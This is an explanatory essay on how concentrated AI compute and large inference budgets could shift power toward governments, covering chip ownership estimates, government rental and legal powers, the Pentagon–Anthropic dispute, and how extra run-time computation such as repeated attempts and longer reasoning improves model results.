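# Concentrated AI compute and the power of governments with very large inference budgets

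## The question and the terms it needs

AI compute is concentrated when one actor, such as a company or a government, controls a large share of the hardware that AI runs on. Developers have long needed a great deal of hardware to build AI models. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose answers got better the longer it calculated. Since then, hardware has also made a large difference to how well a finished model works, so an actor with many chips can get better results from the same model than an actor with few. That raises a question about power, especially where the actor is a government, which already has police, an army and the right to tax.

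Suppose the world's AI hardware were divided equally among everyone alive, and two countries each had 100 million people. In one, the government directs everyone's shares and can use all of that hardware for whatever it likes. In the other, each person directs their own share. Both countries have the same number of chips and can run the same models. Does the government gain abilities that the 100 million people in the other country lack? If so, are those abilities merely useful, or would they let the government overpower anyone who opposed it?

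### Compute, training and inference

Compute is computing capacity for AI, meaning the chips and the calculations they perform. Developers use some of it for training, which makes the model. They run an enormous amount of text and other data through a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and keep adjusting them until the outputs are good. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. The calculation is done once, however many people use the model afterwards. Inference is running the finished model to do work, and every use takes more compute.

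Much the same chips can be used for both training and inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the chips that trained a leading model can then run a vast number of copies of it at once. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put that number in the millions. Training benefits greatly from having the chips in one data centre, while inference spreads fairly easily over many sites. Those who cannot afford to train a model may still be able to run one. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and use them on their own hardware, which is how the government and the 100 million people could have the same model.

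Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and AI services charge by the token. An inference budget is the compute an actor can use to run models. The phrase can refer to the budget for a single task, such as how long a model may work on one mathematical proof, or to the actor's total budget for all tasks. A person with a small total budget can still give one task a fairly large budget by saving up and asking for nothing else.

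The size of an inference budget matters because more money now buys better AI assistance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that everyone used to be able to get the same quality of assistance for about a dollar a day, and compares this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

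People measure inference budgets in money, tokens or chips. Chips are the steadiest unit for comparing a government with a population, because a count of chips doesn't change with market prices. In November 2026 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). A fixed sum of money therefore bought about two and a half times as many tokens as in May. But hardware was getting more expensive to rent, and customers who renewed multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would tend to raise rents.

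### Counting chips

Chips differ a good deal in speed, so a plain count would mislead. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, the research organisation Epoch AI's database of hardware sold by the largest chip designers, explains the conversion. The peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (arithmetic on coarsely rounded numbers, now widely used by AI developers) is divided by the H100's figure, then multiplied by the number of chips. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion such operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million.

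This measures speed on paper, and it can be inaccurate for inference, because a chip that runs a model also needs enough memory and fast connections to the chips around it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied a different index to all the AI chips sold so far and found that their capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit speed had grown only 2.6-fold. According to a Russian-language account of that work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model already holds 262,000 tokens of earlier material and has to process about 1,000 new tokens for each request. On that index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, is worth eight of the older H200, a far bigger gap than the one between their peak speeds. However, in a check with the open-weight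 model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput that the index predicted. Still, two actors with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ severalfold in what they can run if one of them has newer chips, so the opening case is a fair test only if both countries have the same mix of chips.

Owning chips is also different from directing them. Cloud companies own nearly all of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, but Anthropic has rented all of it. Power here depends on who decides what the chips work on. "Pooled compute" therefore means hardware that one actor directs as a whole, regardless of who owns it or where it is. "Equal shares" means the same total hardware, divided so that each person directs the same amount.

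### One person's share

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Some were still waiting to be installed. If a chip takes about three months to go from delivery into service, the equivalent of around 16 million H100s were running. Divided equally among 8.2 billion people, that is about one five-hundredth of an H100 per person, so 100 million people's shares would equal about 195,000 H100s.

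Each person's share, a five-hundredth of a chip, is equivalent to just under three minutes a day on a whole H100, or about seventeen hours a year. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour for hardware in 2024. At that price, one person's share would cost about $33 a year, and the government's 195,000 chips about $3.3 billion.

This is a middling amount by industry standards. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in February 2025 held about 200,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the pool. By the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, nearly nine times the pool. In practice, AI compute is far from equally shared. Epoch AI calculates that five companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

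The total of 16 million is uncertain and already old. If installation takes six months instead of three, it drops to about 12 million. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the total at 17.1 million for early 2026. Growth matters more than either difference. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The running total would reach about 42 million by the end of 2026 if it grew 2.6-fold that year, an extrapolation from the latest yearly growth in all chips sold.

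| Estimate of the world total | H100-equivalents | One person's share | 100 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running at end of 2025, six months to install (Epoch AI) | 12 million | 1/683 of a chip | 146,000 |
| Running at end of 2025, three months to install (Epoch AI) | 16 million | 1/513 | 195,000 |
| Early 2026, Stanford AI Index (Business Today) | 17.1 million | 1/480 | 209,000 |
| Sold by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 20 million | 1/410 | 244,000 |
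| Running at end of 2026, extrapolated | 42 million | 1/197 | 507,000 |

Whichever row is right, the government directs 100 million times as much hardware as any one person in the other country. That is eight orders of magnitude, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

The gap is easiest to see with training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute for models that may need closer regulation. At peak speed, the pool of 195,000 chips would perform that many operations in about seven hours, while one person's share would take about 82,000 years. (Real training runs never reach peak speed, so both times are too short, but the ratio between them holds.) A person with an equal share can therefore run a large model now and then, but will never train one alone. This is why the opening case gives both countries the same models. Otherwise, the government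 might have an advantage simply because its model was better, and we would learn little from the case about the effect of a large inference budget.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who discuss concentrated compute may have quite different comparisons in mind, and evidence about one of them often doesn't carry over to another.

One kind of comparison is between unequal totals. If a government has two million chips and a population has 195,000 altogether, the government has about ten times the hardware and can be expected to do more with it. Most real-life comparisons are of this kind, including those between a large technology company and a small one, or between a government and a single citizen.

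The opening case compares two countries that each have 195,000 chips, which can perform the same number of calculations over a year. The only difference is who decides what the calculations are for: the government in one country, and individual citizens, each with a share of the chips, in the other. If the government still comes out ahead, its advantage must come from being able to use all the chips for one purpose. The case needs two countries because a government that took over its own citizens' shares would leave them with nothing, and the totals would no longer be equal.

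Giving every person on Earth the same amount of compute would not make states equal. At about one five-hundredth of a chip per person, a country of 1.4 billion people has about 2.7 million chips and a country of 10 million has about 19,500. Citizens of the two countries have equal shares, but if both governments pool their people's shares, the larger country's government directs 140 times as much hardware.

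### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest claim about concentrated compute is that it could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages that is enough for "complete world domination". A holder with such a lead could overcome all opposition.

The definition concerns what the holder could do, whether or not it uses that ability. A common example is the United States in the years after 1945, when no other country had atomic bombs. If it had been willing, it might have destroyed Soviet cities with its first few bombs and kept the Soviet Union disrupted while it built more. It might also have failed, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a very large part of its territory and army in the war. The United States never tried, so we can't know whether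 it would have succeeded, and a lead in AI could be just as hard to judge from outside.

Being better at a task, even far better, is much weaker than being able to overcome all opposition. A chess program that beats every human player has no power over any of them. A government whose models find more software flaws than anyone else's has a more useful advantage, but whether it could overcome all opposition depends on what the flaws give access to and how quickly others can repair them.

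Wealth is not enough either. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That was around four million running H100-equivalents, about twenty times the pool in the opening case, but Google still had to pay taxes and obey the courts.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the state of the rest of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. This change happens much faster with AI hardware. A pool of 195,000 chips would have rivalled the world's largest data centre in February 2025, but by that December it was about a ninth of what one company used.

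Bostrom's definition sets a very high bar, and an actor can do enormous harm without meeting it, for instance by starting a war that ruins both sides. The definition also covers the whole world, but a government might be able to overcome all opposition within its borders and still have no hope of defeating a nuclear-armed neighbour. That domestic lead would be enough to end any say its people had in how it rules them.

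## Who holds AI compute and what governments can command

Companies own almost all of the world's AI compute, and a handful of American companies own most of it. A government that wanted a very large inference budget could buy its own chips, but it would be starting with relatively few. It could get access to far more hardware by renting from those companies or using its legal powers over them.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

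Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so researchers estimate who owns them from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from what the companies tell investors about revenue and from typical prices. It then divides the chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Each uncertain input gets a range of values, and a program samples from those ranges many times. The published estimate is the median result, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For chip sales, most intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Epoch AI is most certain about Nvidia's chips and least certain about Amazon's.

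The five largest owners of data centres, often called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google held a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s, including chips it had yet to install. Nearly four million of those came from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 29% of AI compute outside the five hyperscalers belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies, SpaceXAI, businesses that run their own models, and research laboratories, some of them public.

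The hyperscalers rent out much of the compute they own, so a list of users looks quite different from a list of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for the five American developers with the most compute. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
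|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, since outsiders can't see how the parent companies split their hardware between AI research, cloud customers and advertising. In May 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of running compute at 10% to 15%, and the joint share of all five developers at probably under half. The newer estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million, or about half of the lower estimate of 12 million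 running. Much of the rest runs systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram users.

Even OpenAI, the biggest user of AI compute, has little hardware per customer. In 2025 it split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users. That left each user about 1/1,150 of an H100, less than half of what each person would get if the world's AI compute were divided equally. OpenAI's power therefore lies in directing its hardware as a whole.

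These estimates stop at December 2025, and the companies have grown a great deal since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. The Epoch AI analysis from May also includes a simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute between them, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80% of it within five years. This is more an illustration than a forecast, but a government that wanted to command most of the world's AI compute might then have to deal with only two companies.

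### American and Chinese shares

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists these figures, which come from customs records and were new in October 2026. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research. China received about 18% of the chips, but they were slower on average.

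Other estimates of the Chinese share differ widely, mostly because they count different things. Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's AI compute through official channels by the end of 2025. That figure excludes chips they rent in other countries and smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted all three categories in April 2026 and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025, with a range of 9% to 24%.

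China's supply has grown since then, though probably no faster than everyone else's. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute abroad, roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That implies a total of about six million, which would again be around 14% of the world's running compute if the world total has reached 42 million. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are illustrative.

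Even at the high end of that range, the United States has about three times as much compute as China. By the customs figures, it has seven times as much, and about thirty times as much per resident. Europe is further behind. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future, assumes that Europe's share of the world total is about 5%, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025.

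This hardware does not belong to a government just because it is in that government's country. "China" in Epoch AI's ownership data means companies based in mainland China, and the American share is also overwhelmingly private. A government can own chips, rent them, direct by law what private owners do with them, or deny them to someone else.

### What governments own

The United States government's largest known AI machines belong to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories research subjects from nuclear weapons to weather. In November 2025 the Trump administration started the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and put the department in charge of it. The programme's first dedicated machine, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientists in late 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that it has just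 over 4,000 AMD chips with a combined peak of 20 billion billion 8-bit operations per second. That is about the combined peak of 10,000 H100s. Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, and the rest is for sale.

El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is much larger. Its 44,544 AMD chips have about the same 8-bit speed as 44,000 H100s, although the laboratory bought them mainly for high-precision physics. The department's largest planned machine is Solstice, which it announced with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025. Its 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would equal about 230,000 H100s, somewhat more than the government's pool in the opening case. Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, will get two more machines, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with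 Tech Partners* (2026).

European governments own less AI compute. The JUPITER supercomputer, which Germany and the European Union paid for, opened at Jülich in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The European Commission wants to help pay for several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, but private partners would put up much of the money and share control.

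In the Gulf, it is hard to separate AI companies from the state. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and the chairman of G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025, the US government allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s. Both companies need US permission to grow and plan to rent much of their capacity to American firms.

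China's state-owned telephone companies run large data centres. One that China Mobile opened in Hohhot in 2024 has around 20,000 AI chips, but its stated speed equals that of only about 6,800 H100s. The private company Huawei has a much larger centre in nearby Horinger. According to Epoch AI, it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

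| Machine or purchase | Who controls it | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice (announced 2025) | US Department of Energy, with Oracle and Nvidia | 230,000 when complete |
| GB300 chips approved in 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | up to 80,000 |
| GB300 chips approved in 2025 | G42 (United Arab Emirates) | up to 80,000 |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy | 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Germany and the European Union | 24,000 |
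| Lux | US Department of Energy | 10,000 |
| China Mobile, Hohhot | China Mobile (state-owned) | 6,800 |

El Capitan has about a fortieth of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Intelligence agencies don't publish what they own, so the true figures for states may be higher. A fleet close to the size of OpenAI's would be difficult to hide, though. OpenAI's data centres can draw 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and the chips for a fleet that size would make up a noticeable part of Nvidia's sales.

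"Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for compute projects that governments outside the United States support or help to arrange in their national interest. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. According to Epoch AI, companies appear to own most of the hardware, although news reports can give the impression that states own far more of it. A government may have offered land, electricity, cheap loans or a promise to be a customer. In return it gets a data centre within its borders, where its laws apply, but it may have no more right to the chips than any other customer unless the contract says otherwise.

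The Genesis Mission also depends on companies. In its first year it took on 297 projects and secured $2.5 billion in computing resources and technology from its partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. A government that runs its most ambitious AI programme partly on companies' computers has to consider how much computing power it could rent.

### What a government budget can rent

In July, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) attached a figure of $5 billion to the programme. Suppose a government spent all of that renting chips for one year.

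Large customers rarely disclose what they pay for compute, but a rough price can be estimated from OpenAI's spending. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, which puts the price at $2.03 per H100-equivalent per hour. Hourly chip prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, which would bring that to $2.64. At that price, one H100-equivalent would cost about $23,100 for a year (8,760 hours), and $5 billion would rent 216,000 of them for a year.

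Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 suggests that a customer in a hurry may pay more. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Attributing the entire payment to Colossus 1 gives an upper limit of $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour.

| Basis for the price | Price per hour | Rented for $5 billion | Share of 42 million |
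|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 bill | $2.03 | 281,000 | 0.7% |
| The same, plus 30% | $2.64 | 216,000 | 0.5% |
| Colossus lease, upper limit | $5.71 | 100,000 | 0.2% |

The middle row, which is the best guess, gives the government about half a percent of the compute likely to be running at the end of 2026, or slightly more than the 195,000 chips in the opening case. A tenth of the world's compute would cost about $97 billion a year at the same price, around a tenth of what the United States spends on its armed forces. A rich state could find the money, but it would have more trouble finding the chips, because other customers have already booked most of them and a single buyer looking for four million at once would drive up the price.

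### Denying compute to others

A government can also improve its relative position by reducing the compute a rival can get. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk expects the rule to cover nearly all of the large rented clusters it can identify. If ChinaTalk is right and the department enforces the rule, American officials now have a say over about 1.2 million H100-equivalents that they neither own nor rent, which is five times the size of Solstice.

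US officials had used their influence before the rule came out. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, after officials expressed concern. The department had also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba without acting on them. The two companies had applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Southeast Asia.

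Denying others compute doesn't give the government any to run a model on. The new rule also exempts compute used only to rank or recommend content, and it doesn't yet cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

### Directing private compute by law

With 72% of the world's AI compute, the United States would have around 30 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2026, about 140 times what $5 billion would rent. Whether a government can command more than a small fraction of the total therefore depends mainly on what it can make private owners do.

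The main American law for commanding private compute is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president put orders that serve national defence ahead of a company's other business. A company that normally sells the product must accept such an order, and the government must meet the company's usual payment terms. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and demand information from industry. It no longer lets the government take property, because Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

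An order for chip time fits this law fairly well. Cloud companies sell hours on their chips every day, so the government could plausibly demand to be served first. An order for an AI model without its safety restrictions is a harder case, because the developer could argue that it has never sold such a product. No court is known to have ruled on either kind of order.

The US military uses the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of ordinary orders a year, so the basic power is well established. For AI, presidents have mainly used the act's power to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required companies to report very large training runs and any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In February 2026 his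 defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model without the company's restrictions, but he then turned to a different kind of law.

Chinese law gives the state broader powers on paper. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has ordered a mobilisation. The 2010 law's terms are broad enough to cover a data centre, though it was written before AI chips mattered. Beijing is not publicly known to have used either law to take over a company's AI hardware.

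Chinese officials may seldom need laws that let them requisition private compute. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying one model of Nvidia chip. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that the state is also building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool the resources of public and private data centres. If the network works, officials might be able to steer private hardware without requisitioning it. RAND also describes the state's allocation of chips to companies as inefficient, so the network could easily deliver less than its size suggests.

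### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic went to court over who decides what an AI model may do. The department had begun using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under a usage policy for government customers. That September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives this timeline from the company's court filing.

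Neither side made further concessions. On 4 March 2026 Hegseth sent notices designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate procurement laws, which allow the government to keep dangerous suppliers out of its contracts. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the results conflict.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two supply chain risk designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, says the court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that it was unconstitutional because it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

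The second case depended on how to read a law covering the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this required malice, as with a hostile foreign supplier. The majority read "manipulate" as covering any way of arranging or controlling the product, so Anthropic's reasons didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. They still thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

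Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that on this reading the law would presumptively cover every government contractor. The objection is serious because nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 18 November the government urged the full court to deny the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but the designation stands for now.

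The department did not get what it originally wanted. The ruling allows it to remove Claude from its systems and to forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for the department, but does not oblige Anthropic to lift the two restrictions or hand over any hardware. Other federal agencies can still buy from the company. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller developer might have given in to such financial pressure.

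Hegseth's first announcement was much broader than the designation the court upheld. He declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon and rent Anthropic most of its chips. If they had fully complied, Anthropic would have lost those chips.

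## How extra computation at run time improves results

An actor with a large inference budget can run more tasks or use more computation on each one. Using more on each task is more likely to give the actor abilities that others lack, because it can produce answers the model would otherwise miss, whereas running more tasks only gets more of the same work done.

A user can apply extra computation at run time in five main ways: letting a model reason for longer, having it make many attempts, searching among partial solutions, letting it revise its work after feedback, or setting up a team of AI agents. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes serial scaling, which extends a single line of reasoning, from parallel scaling, which produces separate answers and then chooses among them. Each tenfold increase in compute often adds about the same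 number of percentage points to accuracy, until the gains run out.

### Longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it does very little on a hard question if it has to answer straight away. It does more if it writes out its working first, and later steps can use the text of earlier ones. It can also catch a mistake and try another approach. Developers now train models to produce long working of this kind, called a chain of thought, and users can often limit its length.

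The cost of reasoning is at least proportional to its length, because the user pays for every token. Long reasoning is also slow. The model writes its tokens one after another, so there is a limit to how much extra chips can shorten the wait.

Beyond some point, more reasoning stops helping and may even lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested R1-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, on difficult science questions with different limits on its reasoning. The model got 41.4% right with 2,000 tokens per question and 55.6% with 10,000, but only 53.1% with 16,000. At the highest limit, 2.8 answers changed from right to wrong for every one that changed from wrong to right. Across six open-weight models, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that on average 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked.

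Some of the apparent harm is an illusion, however. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) studied chains of thought still unfinished after about 2,000 tokens, where accuracy usually falls as length increases. Chains for easy questions finish early, so the remaining ones are increasingly for hard questions, and their accuracy falls even if the extra reasoning spoils no answers. In the paper's tests of small models, this change in the mix of questions explained the decline wherever there was one. It can't easily explain the right answers that turned wrong in *When More Thinking Hurts*, because there the answer to the same question changed.

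The useful length also depends on the model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares public test results for models released in successive half-years. On most of the tests, scores peaked at higher token counts for newer models. In every period, though, the gain from each extra token shrank as budgets grew.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A user can ask many times and keep the best answer. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

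1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten attempts, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off. Reaching 50% takes 693 attempts, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600.

A thousand attempts use about a thousand times the compute of one, or somewhat less if they run together, because they share the same question. An owner with enough chips can run them all at once and wait about as long as for a single attempt, whereas one very long chain of thought can't be split up this way.

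Extra attempts don't help if a model has no chance of solving the problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at problems from programming contests. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of them with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none.

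### Tasks of mixed difficulty

The formula applies to one task, but a real workload contains many, and p may differ enormously between them. The table shows the results for a workload with equal numbers of tasks at four levels of difficulty.

| Attempts per task | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 18.9% |
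| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 90.8% |

Each difficulty group goes from mostly failing to nearly always succeeding within about a hundredfold increase in computation. The overall success rate rises much more slowly, by 16 to 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase, because each increase mainly makes the next-hardest group solvable.

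Brown and colleagues found similarly slow curves in real tests. They measured "coverage", the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt, and found that it grew as they increased the number of attempts up to 10,000-fold. Coverage often followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor always had the same proportional effect. This was puzzling because, under the formula, failures on any one task fall exponentially, which is much faster.

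Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why the overall failure rate falls slowly in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They went back to the results for individual maths problems and confirmed that failures on each one fell exponentially with more attempts. The overall curve was slower because of a small share of tasks with an extremely low chance of success per attempt (p), which the model kept failing long after it had solved the rest. They also proved that if the density of tasks near p = 0 follows p^(b−1), the overall failure rate after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), and that the reverse holds under mild conditions. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would only halve the failures, and a thousand times as many would cut them to an eighth.

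The slow curve makes it hard to solve nearly every task, because the last few take far more compute than the rest. But it also means that anyone with a very large budget can keep solving new tasks after a smaller budget would have run out.

### What fails without a verifier

Solving a task once in a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right. This requires a verifier, which is any test of whether an answer is right. Software can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and programmers can run code against a set of tests. When Brown and colleagues used such tests on a set of real software bugs, an open-weight model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250.

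They also tried maths word problems, this time without letting the system check its answers. Raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, which took a hundred times as much compute, increased the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the accuracy of their best method for picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

One of those methods was a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. A right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will lose such a vote, and more attempts only make that more certain. Another was a reward model, a second AI model trained to score answers, which fails because it accepts some wrong answers. Suppose p is 0.1% and the reward model accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones. Out of 10,000, it will accept about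 ten right and a hundred wrong. In both cases only about one accepted answer in eleven is right, so a larger budget doesn't help.

Software tests can also give wrong results. In the set of real bugs, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run again on the same solution. Of the 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected solutions known to be correct.

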